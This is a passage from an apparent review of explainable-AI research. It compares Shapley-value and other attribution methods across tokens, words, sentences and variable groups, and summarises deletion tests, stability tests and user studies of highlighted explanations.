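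The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people should build classifiers they can read for important decisions. If a lender decides with five understandable variables and a short rule, the rule itself explains the decision. No separate explanatory model is needed that could misrepresent the classifier, and mistakes are easier to find. Vidal and Ferry quote Rudin and colleagues as saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws". A classifier with few variables also requires less personal data, whereas a lender that gives a short explanation of a large classifier still has to collect data for every variable.

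Vidal and Ferry argue that one can often choose a simple model without losing accuracy, because for many real tasks, many different models predict almost equally well. A good simple model is likely to exist where there are many good models, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular task.

Some results for text support using linear classifiers. In the newsgroup study by Arras and colleagues, a linear classifier was as accurate as the neural networks. On the web pages that Martens and Provost studied, a linear classifier was right 96.2% of the time and a nonlinear one 93.3%. But these linear classifiers used very large vocabularies, so the results don't show that a few variables are enough.

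Martens and Provost's other results suggest that a few words would not have been enough for their task. A decision tree with 327 nodes, built to reproduce their classifier, matched only 87% of its decisions. They also needed more than 2,000 of the highest-weighted words to explain even half of the pages. Each page had a short explanation, but the explanations shared few words. Modern optimisation might find a better tree than their 2014 software did, though probably not one that a person could read at a glance.

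Classifiers that use only a few variables are more promising for tables, where each column already measures something relevant, but they can still be less accurate. Martens and Provost report that lenders generally accepted only linear models with a few intuitive variables, even when nonlinear models predicted better.

The variables may also be harder to interpret than they look. Martens and Provost's linear classifier multiplied each word's count by the logarithm of how rare the word was across all documents. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that appears in ten of them gets a factor of 6.9, and a word that appears in half of them gets 0.69. Two words with equal weights and equal counts could therefore differ tenfold in their contributions, and a reader couldn't tell why from the words alone.

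Combining many measurements into one variable makes a classifier shorter but moves the complexity into the calculation of that variable. The loan rule in Biradar and colleagues' example has only four variables, but one of them is a credit score. An applicant who is refused a loan because of that score gets a one-item explanation and still has to ask how the score was calculated.

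## Whether explanations at different granularities agree

An analyst who wants scores for words can add up the scores of the model's finer inputs, or score each word directly by keeping or removing it whole. The two methods often give different numbers. Supporters of scoring a model's own inputs say that an analyst can always add up fine scores into coarser ones later. If the sums always matched the direct scores, the choice of units would matter much less, because anyone could convert a fine explanation into a coarse one.

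Suppose a classifier that detects messages about heavy rain has learned the idiom "raining cats and dogs". For simplicity, it looks for only three tokens, "rain", "-ing" and "cats", and gives 6 points if all three are present and 0 otherwise. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order of adding the tokens. The last token added always contributes all 6 points, and each token comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 2 points and the two pieces of "raining" total 4. If the units are words instead, "raining" and "cats" each come last in half the orders, so "raining" gets 3 points.

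| Units | "Raining" | "Cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, added up | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Words | 3 | 3 |

Both rows add up to 6, and both describe the same classifier and the same message.

### Equal shares

In general, when an effect requires $k$ units to be present together, each is equally likely to come last, so each gets a $1/k$ share of the effect. The same holds when any one of $k$ units is enough to produce the effect, because each is equally likely to come first. Splitting a word in two can therefore give it two shares instead of one.

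Let $T$ be the set of tokens in an interaction worth $I$, and let $S$ be the tokens that make up one word. Adding up the token scores gives the word

$$\frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, I,$$

while scoring whole words gives it $I/m$, where $m$ is the number of words that $T$ touches. In the idiom, these are 2/3 × 6 = 4 and 6/2 = 3.

The two results agree when $T$ contains the same number of tokens from each word represented in it. They therefore agree for an interaction within a single group, which is why the scores for "not" and "bad" in the earlier example added up to the score for the whole phrase. They also agree for an interaction between two tokens in different words. We can write any classifier's outputs for all the subsets of an input as a sum of single-token effects and interactions, so the rule accounts for every gap between the two calculations, provided both remove text in the same way.

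Adding up token scores also makes a word's score depend on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the other words. If it split "cats" into "cat" and "-s", the idiom would have four tokens worth 1.5 each, and the total for "raining" would fall from 4 to 3. Tokenizers often split specialist terms, and Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of a blood pressure reading such as 68/40. If the tokenizer splits a reading into three tokens, the reading gets three shares of every interaction that needs all three, while a word left whole gets one.

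### When adding up is safe

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that two conditions together are enough to make the results agree. The first is that the model adds up separate contributions from the groups:

$$f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_{G_i}),$$

where $x_{G_i}$ stands for the variables in group $G_i$. The second is that variables in different groups are statistically independent. Each group's score is then $f_i(x_{G_i})$ minus its average value, whether one adds up the variables' scores or treats the group as a single unit.

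Independence matters because the method handles absent variables by averaging the model's output over their likely values, given the present ones. Suppose a table lists a person's income in three currencies, and the model uses only the third column. Any one column reveals the others, so whichever comes first gets all the credit. If this person's income raises the prediction by 6, averaging over all orders gives each column 2. If the first two columns form one group and the third another, adding up the columns' credit gives the groups 4 and 2, but treating each group as a unit gives 3 and 3, even though the model is additive.

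Jullum and colleagues note that real data rarely meet both conditions, but the results can sometimes agree anyway. To measure the gaps, they simulated ten variables, divided them into three or five groups, and varied the correlation between variables from 0 to 0.9. With linear models, stronger correlation widened the gap, but adding products of two variables from different groups did not, as expected from equal sharing, which gives each group one share of such a product. In another simulation, they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87, and the gap stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was small. Strong correlation therefore does little harm if the analyst puts the correlated variables in the same group.

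A third kind of model, built from cosines and more complicated terms for pairs of variables, gave a large gap even when all the variables were independent. Equal sharing doesn't explain this result, because those terms also involve only two variables each. The researchers estimated the averages from 1,000 random samples, so sampling error may have contributed.

They recommend treating groups of variables as single units, partly because exact Shapley values for 50 variables take over ten trillion times as much computation as values for five groups. The results are also easy to read. In their car insurance example, they put a random forest's 23 variables into three groups. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted chance of another claim, while his track record raised it. Their software for R and Python, *shapr* (2025),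 includes group explanations. However, a group's score can hide a single variable that matters. They also suggest comparing several groupings, because there is no agreed standard for choosing one.

### Does the model treat the group as a unit?

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, use interactions to test whether the model treats a proposed group as a unit. An AND interaction requires all its members to be present, as in the idiom, while an OR interaction requires at least one. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", for example, either adjective might be enough to produce the same negative effect. They prove the equal-sharing rule for both kinds of interaction.

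They then define a new score for a group $S$. It counts only interactions that include every member of the group, and takes the group's share of each:

$$\psi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\, I(T),$$

where $I(T)$ is the sum of the AND and OR effects of $T$. For "raining" in the idiom, this is 2/3 × 6 = 4. The new score is therefore different from treating the word as a single unit in the Shapley value, which gives 3.

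Their main theorem explains when the members' Shapley values add up to this group score:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = \psi(S) + \sum_{\substack{T \cap S \neq \emptyset \\ T \not\supseteq S}} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, I(T).$$

The last term contains the interactions that involve some but not all members of the group. Suppose the rain classifier also gives 2 points whenever "rain" is present.

| How the analyst scores "raining" | Score |
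|---|---|
| Add up the tokens' Shapley values | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Treat the word as a single unit | 5 |
| Use the new group score | 4 |

The theorem accounts for the difference between 6 and 4, since the extra 2 points belong to "rain" alone, but it doesn't explain the 5. Zheng and colleagues introduce the problem as a conflict between scores for different partitions of the input. In the original idiom, however, their group score and the token total are both 4, while treating the word as a unit still gives 3. The theorem therefore covers only part of the problem they set out to solve.

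The new score is also a poor measure of a group's overall importance. If "excellent" adds 5 points and "film" never has any effect, "excellent film" scores zero because the two words don't interact. Zero makes sense as a measure of their interaction, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much the phrase contributed.

The researchers turn the same idea into three measures of whether a group is a unit. $R$ takes one member of the group and compares the part of its Shapley value that comes from whole-group interactions with the part that comes from all others. $R'$ does this with the absolute size of each effect, so that opposite effects can't cancel. $Q$ applies the second approach to the whole group:

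$$Q(S) = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}{\displaystyle\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}.$$

All three range from 0 to 1. When "rain" is also worth 2 points on its own, $R$ is 0.5 for "rain" and 1 for "-ing", and $Q$ for the word is 4/6, or about 0.67.

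Calculating these measures requires deciding how much of the model's behaviour is AND and how much is OR. Zheng and colleagues choose the division that minimises the total absolute size of the effects, but more than one division can reach that minimum. Each row below reproduces all four outputs from the "not bad" example (0, −1, −3 and +2) with effects whose absolute sizes add up to the minimum, 8.

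| "Not" alone | "Bad" alone | AND effect of both | OR effect of both | Group score for "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +5 | −1 | 4 |
| +2 | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

The Shapley values are +2 and 0 in both cases, but the group score can be 4 or 0, and $R$ for "not" can be 1 or 0. $Q$ is 0.75 either way, so it is the most reliable of the three measures in this example.

The researchers trained networks to reproduce 20 artificial functions with known interactions, then tested the measures on them. Average $Q$ was 0.948 for groups that always acted as a whole, 0.590 for groups that sometimes did, and 0.013 for groups that never did. This is good evidence that the measures work when the interactions are simple and the network has learned them well.

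The evidence from language is weaker. In film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743 on BERT and 0.746 on LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which splits the film title in "rivaling blair witch", had a $Q$ of 0.425 on BERT. A reader would expect this order, but these are only two phrases, and 0.425 is far from zero. Nobody knows the true interactions in BERT, so agreement with human intuition can't confirm that the measure is right.

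The measures also take a lot of computation, because they need the model's output for every subset of the units. The researchers used ten words per sentence, which gives 1,024 subsets. For KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, professional players chose ten stones to analyse while the rest of the board stayed fixed. The groups they scored included both traditional shapes that players had marked and the program's strongest interactions. This is a useful compromise for someone who prefers human-chosen units, since people can propose groups and then use the model's behaviour to test which ones it processes together.

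### The case against adding up

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue that a group's score shouldn't depend on how someone records the facts inside it. They use a made-up credit model with three variables: the number of payments up to three months late ($x_1$), the number more than three months late ($x_2$) and yearly income ($x_3$). Its output is

$$\sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3),$$

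where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. One applicant has values of 0, 40 and 20, and the baseline is zero for every variable. Either the 40 late payments or the income is enough to push the output from almost 0 to almost 1, so each gets about ½.

A lender could instead record the total number of late payments (40) and the number more than three months late (also 40). The output is the same for every applicant, but three variables are now each enough on their own, so each gets about ⅓ and the combined share for late payments rises to ⅔. If late payments are treated as a single unit, they get ½ under both systems.

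Scoring the group as a unit also avoids impossible records. Computing separate Shapley values for the two late-payment columns requires considering an applicant with 40 payments over three months late but no late payments in total.

In another of their examples, an applicant's record gets worse, but the summed score for late payments falls from 1.33 to 1.16, while the score for late payments as one group stays at 1.00. Similarly, when the researchers changed one payment in a real credit record from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late, the summed score fell under both Shapley values and integrated gradients, but the group score did not.

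However, the made-up examples depend on scoring probabilities. On the log-odds scale, the output is −10 + $x_1$ + 2$x_2$ + $x_3$, and late payments get 80 points under both ways of recording them, whether one adds up or groups. The applicant whose record gets worse also gets a higher score for late payments on that scale, as expected. An analyst who meets such a conflict should check whether it disappears in log-odds. Real networks have interactions on either scale, so switching to log-odds won't always help, but the choice of scale can matter a great deal. Delaunay tested models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options, using planted rules that any one of several triggers could set off. Shapley values recovered between 89.3% and 100% of the interactions in these rules on the log-odds scale, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% on the probability scale.

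Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, reject sums for a different reason. In their example, a computer system fails only if two components both fail. When both are healthy, either one fully explains why the system is running, so the pair shouldn't score more than each component does alone. Their measure gives 1 to each component and 1 to the pair. Like the lists that guarantee a decision, it measures how far fixing some variables settles the outcome, and it isn't meant to divide a prediction among its causes. Their argument shows that sums are a poor way to measure this, but it doesn't count against using sums to divide credit.

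### The case for adding up

The opposing case comes from research on paying people for training data. A company that trains a model on several owners' data might pay each owner according to how much their data improved it. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that treating each owner as a single unit allows a "shell company attack", in which an owner splits their data among several nominal owners to increase their total payment.

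Suppose two owners have 100 photographs each, and a model gains 6 points whether it trains on one of the photographs or all of them. Each owner gets 3 points. If one owner splits its collection between two companies, there are three units with 2 points each, so that owner gets 4 and the other gets 2. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total under a condition that often holds when performance levels off as similar data accumulate.

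Their remedy is to value every photograph separately and add up the values, which gives each owner 3 points however anyone arranges the companies. They require that a group's value stay the same when others divide up the remaining data differently, and they prove that the sum is the only method that meets this requirement along with four versions of the usual Shapley conditions. Adding up can be slow because it needs a value for every item, so they also developed a way to estimate the sum directly.

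A lender could make a variable look less important by changing how the inputs are grouped. Suppose 6 points of an applicant's score depend on age together with five details about the applicant's job. If the job details form one group, age gets 3 points. If the lender lists them as five separate units, age gets 1, although the classifier hasn't changed. Calculating a share for each column and adding the shares within each group would prevent this kind of regrouping. But age would then always get 1 point, and the lender could lower that further by recording the job in more columns.

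The main weakness in applying the theorem to classifiers is that it assumes everyone agrees on the smallest items. A photograph in a training set is a natural item, but a token depends on the tokenizer, a pixel depends on the camera's resolution, and a column depends on whoever designed the table. Sums don't depend on how people group the smallest items, but they do depend on how people define them. By contrast, treating a group as a single unit gives a result that doesn't depend on how someone divides the inside of the group, but does depend on how they divide everything outside it.

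Uniqueness can't settle the dispute, because the rival method is also unique. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) presents the proof that only treating groups as units satisfies the usual four conditions when they are applied to groups. In the idiom, removing either "raining" or "cats" loses all 6 points, so the two words are interchangeable and symmetry between groups requires 3 each. Lee and colleagues apply symmetry to the members, so the three tokens must get 2 each, which gives "raining" 4. Both theorems are correct, but they differ on whether equal treatment applies to groups or to their members.

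The Owen value, which adds the members of each group consecutively, gives scores that agree at both levels. In the idiom, it gives 1.5 to "rain", 1.5 to "-ing" and 3 to "cats", so the token scores add up to the scores for whole words. They agree because the words determine the token scores, and someone still has to choose how to group the tokens. For gene data, which can have a very large number of variables, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls the sum of its members' scores a natural score for a group when the groups don't overlap and together cover the input.

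### Totals and averages

Even when everyone uses the same fine scores, they can summarise them differently. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They gave a Shapley value to each video frame and each word of the question and answers, then measured how much the video contributed in two ways. One is the video's share of the total:

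$$\frac{\sum_{i \in V} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|},$$

where $V$ is the set of frames. The other averages the absolute scores within the video, the question and the answers separately, then takes the video's share of the three averages. A share of a third would mean that the video counted as much as the question and the answers.

The table below gives three models' results on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view.

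| Model | Frames | Video's share by total | Video's share per item | Accuracy with the video | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 20% | 20% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 72% | 46% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | up to 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 70% | 44% |

FrozenBiLM appears to make little use of the video when influence is totalled, but its frames have almost a third of the influence when it is averaged per item. VideoLLaMA3 shows the opposite pattern. The number of frames explains much of this. If a video has 30 points of influence in total, ten frames average 3 points each and 100 frames average 0.3, although the video as a whole matters just as much. Neighbouring frames also look alike, so when any one of them would be enough, the credit is split between them.

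Pollard and Wray conclude that models undervalue frames compared with text. For the long-video models, this is fair for single frames but misleading for the video as a whole. Removing the whole video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 26 percentage points but didn't lower FrozenBiLM's, which was already at chance. The total share ranks these two models correctly, but the share per item does not. The total isn't a reliable guide either, because LLaVA-Video also lost 26 points and its share was only half of VideoLLaMA3's.

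Both measures use absolute values, which makes them depend on granularity in another way. Two frames with scores of +5 and −5 contribute 10 to the total, but if their effects are additive, a single unit containing both frames would score 0. Dividing an input into smaller units can therefore make it look more influential.

Text explanations require the same choice between totals and averages. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores. Suppose one token in a 20-token sentence scores 10 and the rest score 0, while both tokens in a two-token sentence score 1. The long sentence has the higher total (10 versus 2) but the lower average (0.5 versus 1). Averaging stops long sentences from scoring highly just because they are long, but it also dilutes the score of a single important word. According to the paper,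 methods that remove parts of the text can score whole sentences directly, which avoids the choice.

### Stating the units

Readers can interpret these differences only if researchers report what they did. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods organises the field around five choices other than the choice of units: what the model's output means when some inputs are absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow between the reference and the input, how to alter the input, and how to pass a score back through a network.

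Under the second item of their ten-item checklist for published studies, authors should state what counts as a feature (pixels, image regions, tokens, pieces of tokens or groups of columns) and how they grouped them. They should also state whether they took absolute values, normalised the scores or aggregated them before display. The answer can be very short. The checklist's example for a credit-risk model is that the features are the 14 columns of the table.

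Delaunay's November 2026 audit uses words as the main units because people reason in words. It repeats the analysis with the model's own tokens to check whether grouping tokens into words loses accuracy. It also specifies two ways to make a unit absent, deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder.

The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and Sarpong and Commey consider the right unit for large language models an open question. When two methods seem to disagree, they suggest first checking that both explain the same output at the same granularity. The 4 and the 3 for "raining" are both Shapley values and differ only because the units differ, so they would fail this check.

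## What tests on models and people show about granularity

Word scores and sentence scores can disagree even when both are correct, so an analyst needs a reason other than correctness to prefer one. Researchers have mostly asked whether the scores are reliable and whether they help readers.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Many of the comparisons so far relied on deletion tests, in which the tester removes units one at a time, highest-scoring first, and records the model's output. If the scores are good, the output for the original class falls quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds units in the same order, so good scores should make the output rise quickly. Testers usually summarise each test by the area under the curve of recorded outputs.

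Comparing explanations that use different units requires a common scale. Suppose a review has 100 words in ten sentences, and a classifier changes its decision after losing either the 15 highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring sentence, which is 30 words long. The sentence is 10% of the units but 30% of the words, while the 15 words are 15% by either measure, so sentences look better only if we count units. Counting units favors larger units, which is why *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) plots the share of words removed.

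However, counting the words removed favours fine units, because removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words, which add to the count. Removing words one sentence at a time can also reproduce any sentence order, so the best order for words is at least as good as the best order for sentences.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran a deletion test on BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They trained these models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, medical abstracts by five types of condition, and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. They then removed tokens or sentences, highest-scoring first, until the predicted class changed. The table gives the average share of BERT's input text they had to remove when they used SHAP scores.

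| Texts | Removing tokens | Removing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 15% | 61% |
| Medical abstracts | 25% | 55% |
| Wikipedia articles | 38% | 57% |

In one example, the important words were spread throughout a review, so the class might not change until nearly every sentence containing one was removed. This may explain why the gap is so large.

Scoring sentences directly also did better on the same test than adding up their token scores, for every model and dataset. Ranking sentences by summed token scores meant removing 68% of the average film review, compared with 61% for direct scoring. This is to be expected, since direct scoring and the test both measure the effect of removing whole sentences.

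### What missing words do to a classifier

The 15% figure may flatter the token scores, since scattered gaps damage a review and the damage alone may change the classifier's answer.

*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that judges every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" reverses its output, so "was" looks like strong evidence of a good review. This explanation shows how the classifier treats broken sentences, but tells us little about how it classifies ordinary ones.

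To measure how unusual altered text is for real models, they removed either five words or one sentence from passages and recorded each model's internal summary of the result. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the altered passages from the originals using only those summaries. Random guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Altered text detected, five words removed | Altered text detected, one sentence removed |
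|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81% | 57% |
| DistilBERT | 79% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | 86% | 70% |
| ELECTRA | 92% | 60% |

Removing a sentence was harder to detect than removing five words, even though the sentences averaged about 27 words. In another experiment, Rychener and colleagues removed the same number of words either as a whole sentence or at random. Removing random words shifted BERT's summaries a distance of 8.6 from those of normal text, compared with 4.1 for removing a sentence.

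This is good evidence that removing sentences produces more natural input, but weaker evidence that word scores are wrong, because a model can detect that a passage is odd and still classify it correctly.

### The number of subsets

Fine units also create far more combinations for an explanation method to explore. The Wikipedia passages averaged 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences. Because each unit can be present or absent, a passage of that length has about $2^{137.7} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{41}$ versions if the units are words, but only about $2^{5.1} \approx 34$ if they are sentences.

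Rychener and colleagues built a sentence-based method, GUTEK, which runs the classifier on the versions of a text with the fewest sentences removed and fits a linear model to the outputs. They tested it on models that judge whether a passage answers a question. The correct explanation is the sentence that contains the answer, and a score of 100 means the method always picked exactly that sentence. For methods that score words or tokens, they added up the scores within each sentence.

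| Method | Runs of the model | Score on a classification model | Score on a question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK (sentences) | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME (words, added up) | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME (words, added up) | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Gradients (tokens, added up) | none with text removed | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Random choice | none | 24.6 | 25.4 |

The comparison at ten runs is uneven, because ten outputs are enough to estimate five sentence scores but far too few to estimate 138 word scores. Even 100 runs are fewer than the number of words. In a fairer comparison on a random selection of the examples, reported in a footnote, GUTEK also beat LIME when LIME had 1,000 runs.

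The gradient method's result complicates the case for sentences. The method scores tokens from the slope of the model's output, without removing anything, and it did as well as GUTEK on the question-answering model. Token scores can therefore contain the right information. LIME's difficulty seems to come from removing words and running the model too few times, rather than from using small units. The benchmark also counts whole sentences as the right answers, so a word-level method gets no credit for finding the exact phrase that answers the question.

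Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may suit short texts such as tweets better than sentences do, and that paragraphs may be better for long documents whose sentences depend heavily on one another.

### Whether the scores stay the same

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes when nothing relevant has changed. Zafar and colleagues checked this with two randomisation tests, each comparing two explanations of the same text. They took the highest-scoring quarter of the units from each explanation and divided the number of units in both sets by the number in either, which gives 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. They limited the SHAP comparisons to 1,000 texts per dataset.

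The different-initialisations test compares two versions of each model that differ only in their random starting weights. The two versions agreed on 96% to 98% of film reviews and Wikipedia articles, so their explanations should be similar. With SHAP, the typical overlap between their explanations was 5 to 22 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens on film reviews and medical abstracts, but 4 to 25 points lower on Wikipedia articles.

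The untrained-model test compared a trained model with a copy whose final layers had been reset to random values. The two models' explanations should differ, because the copy has lost what those layers learned. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the explanations overlapped less for sentences than for tokens. BERT and its copy shared no top sentences in 49% of the film reviews, and no top tokens in 8%.

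Much of the untrained-model result could come from how few sentences a review contains. An average film review has ten sentences, so the top quarter is only two or three. Two random selections from ten sentences have no sentence in common 62% of the time if each contains two sentences, and 29% of the time if each contains three. Two random quarters of the words in a 232-word review would almost always overlap. Sentences therefore look better than words on this test even if the scores are meaningless.

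Chance can't explain the good results on the different-initialisations test. The two versions of BERT agreed on the entire top quarter of sentences in 53% of film reviews, whereas two randomly chosen pairs of sentences would match once in 45 tries.

The results also depend on the attribution method, and coarser units don't make every method more reliable. With integrated gradients, sentence attributions were usually more consistent than token attributions between the two trained versions, but they did worse on the untrained-model test in 10 of 12 cases, even though chance helped them.

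Zafar and colleagues also ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text. Its results vary because it tries a random sample of subsets of the input. When they scored sentences directly, the typical overlap between runs was 12 to 67 points higher than for tokens. This is likely because a review with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets, and their settings allowed 2,068 model evaluations, enough to try them all. A 232-token review has $2^{232}$ subsets, and the settings allowed only 2,512 evaluations.

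Adding up token scores to rank sentences did not improve stability. In nine of the 12 cases, the sentence rankings were no more consistent than the token rankings, and often less so. The stability therefore comes from having few units to score, and dividing the text into any ten pieces would probably provide it.

### Results on large language models

Zafar et al. and Rychener et al. studied BERT-era models, which are far smaller than current language models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that similar problems persist in larger models, but they give less consistent support for using sentences as the units of explanation.

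Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show why a deletion test needs a comparison with random removal. They tested seven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on four tasks. For each text, they kept the fifth of the tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then measured how much of the original prediction survived:

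$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}.$$

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well two random words would do, so Basu and Chakraborty repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same size and report how often the explanation does better. Here it did better 92% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 68% when they were replaced with different words.

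When the other tokens were deleted, explanations lost to random tokens more often than they won in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method tested. Some of these results were close to a tie, including one win rate of 49.6%, but others were clearly worse than chance. In one comparison, a Llama model's explanations won 86.4% of the time when the other tokens were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced. The choice of filler for text can matter as much as the colour used to cover an image patch. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates, possibly because deleting four fifths of the text damages it so badly.

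Basu and Chakraborty tested only tokens, so their results don't show how tokens compare with sentences. But they do make the 15% and 61% in Zafar and colleagues' deletion test hard to interpret without knowing how much random text one would have to remove.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* offers a more direct comparison. It uses sentences partly to reduce computation. One of its methods replaces each sentence of a prompt with end-of-text markers and measures the effect. Another averages token scores from integrated gradients over each sentence. In the main results for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, replacing whole sentences did better than averaging token scores on a standard deletion test in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

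However, that deletion test also replaces sentences with end-of-text markers, which gives an obvious advantage to the method that does the same. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, the measure was the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. Here the averaged token scores did better instead, on three of four models. On the largest Qwen model, they scored 0.58, compared with 0.23 for removing sentences. This measure isn't ideal either, because relevant sentences needn't all matter equally.

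*TokenShapley* (2025) reports that, on 197 examples, its token-level method correctly identified the source of a statement in a response 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 70% for a method that compared the meanings of whole sentences. But the methods differ in more than their units, because the sentence-level method relies on similarity, and two sentences can have similar meanings without one having influenced the other.

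Rezaee and colleagues, who treat sentences as the smallest units that express a complete thought, found that sentence scores computed from token gradients agreed poorly with other methods. On Llama 3.1, one such method's top sentence was among the top two chosen by a sentence-level version of LIME only 20% of the time, compared with 63% for a method that removes one sentence at a time. But LIME also works by removing sentences, so the higher agreement doesn't establish that removal is more accurate.

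In long conversations, the choice of units may matter less than how the method follows information from one step to the next. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) scores sentences because attention often spikes on punctuation and common words. In one conversation, an airline's AI agent promised a full refund from travel insurance. A single round of scoring pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which didn't mention insurance. Tracing each important message back to the messages it depended on led to the customer's health problem. On one set of conversations, this repeated tracing raised the average share of original sources found by the two strongest methods from 18% to 87%, though the units were sentences both times.

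### Highlighting words or sentences for readers

Zafar and colleagues also tested how highlights affect people. They randomly assigned paid online workers to see texts with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights covered the 10% of the text that BERT had relied on most, according to SHAP. To keep the amount equal, the researchers cut short any sentence highlight that would have exceeded this limit, so some people in the sentence group saw only part of a sentence highlighted.

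Each person classified 50 texts, so the number of answers implies that 43 people judged film reviews and 39 judged Wikipedia articles, with 12 to 15 in each group.

| Highlights | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: average time | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35 min | 62% | 38 min |
| Words | 80% | 35 min | 61% | 52 min |
| Sentences | 84% | 35 min | 65% | 34 min |

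The paper says that sentences led to significantly better performance than words, but its accuracy tests don't support this. The p-values for sentences against words were 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia articles, both above the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers set to account for multiple comparisons. The tests also treat each person's 50 answers as if they came from 50 different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

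The difference in time on Wikipedia articles was large, but times in the word group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. With about 12 people, a few slow readers could account for much of the gap. The results are consistent with a real advantage for sentences, but the study is too small to establish one.

On film reviews, workers did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when the task is hard. The workers had to judge the text, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they understood the classifier.

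*HoT* (2025) found that people checked a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when the model had highlighted supporting facts in its own answer. The model writes these highlights as part of the answer, so they needn't match what influenced it. *HoT* also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

### Letting people choose the segments

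Boyle and colleagues built CafGa, a tool that lets users divide a prompt into segments by hand and estimates a Shapley value for each one. It also displays deletion and insertion curves so that users can check the result.

In one example, GPT-4o mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" from their sentences, those phrases got high scores, and the explanation's faithfulness score on CafGa's curves rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

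In the main study, ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning, made explanations for five kinds of task, including answering questions and judging reviews. Four other experts then compared these explanations with those of two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, choosing the most helpful explanation in each of ten sets of three.

| Task | Made by people | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
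|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a short passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Judging reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in prompts | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Combining several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Understanding long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Average | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Four experts each chose from ten sets, which gives about 40 choices. If these were independent, the margin of error on the 64% would be about 15 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because each expert made about ten of the choices, so one person with unusual tastes could shift the result considerably. The rows for single tasks are based on only a handful of choices each, so the 50% for PartitionSHAP on prompts is almost uninformative.

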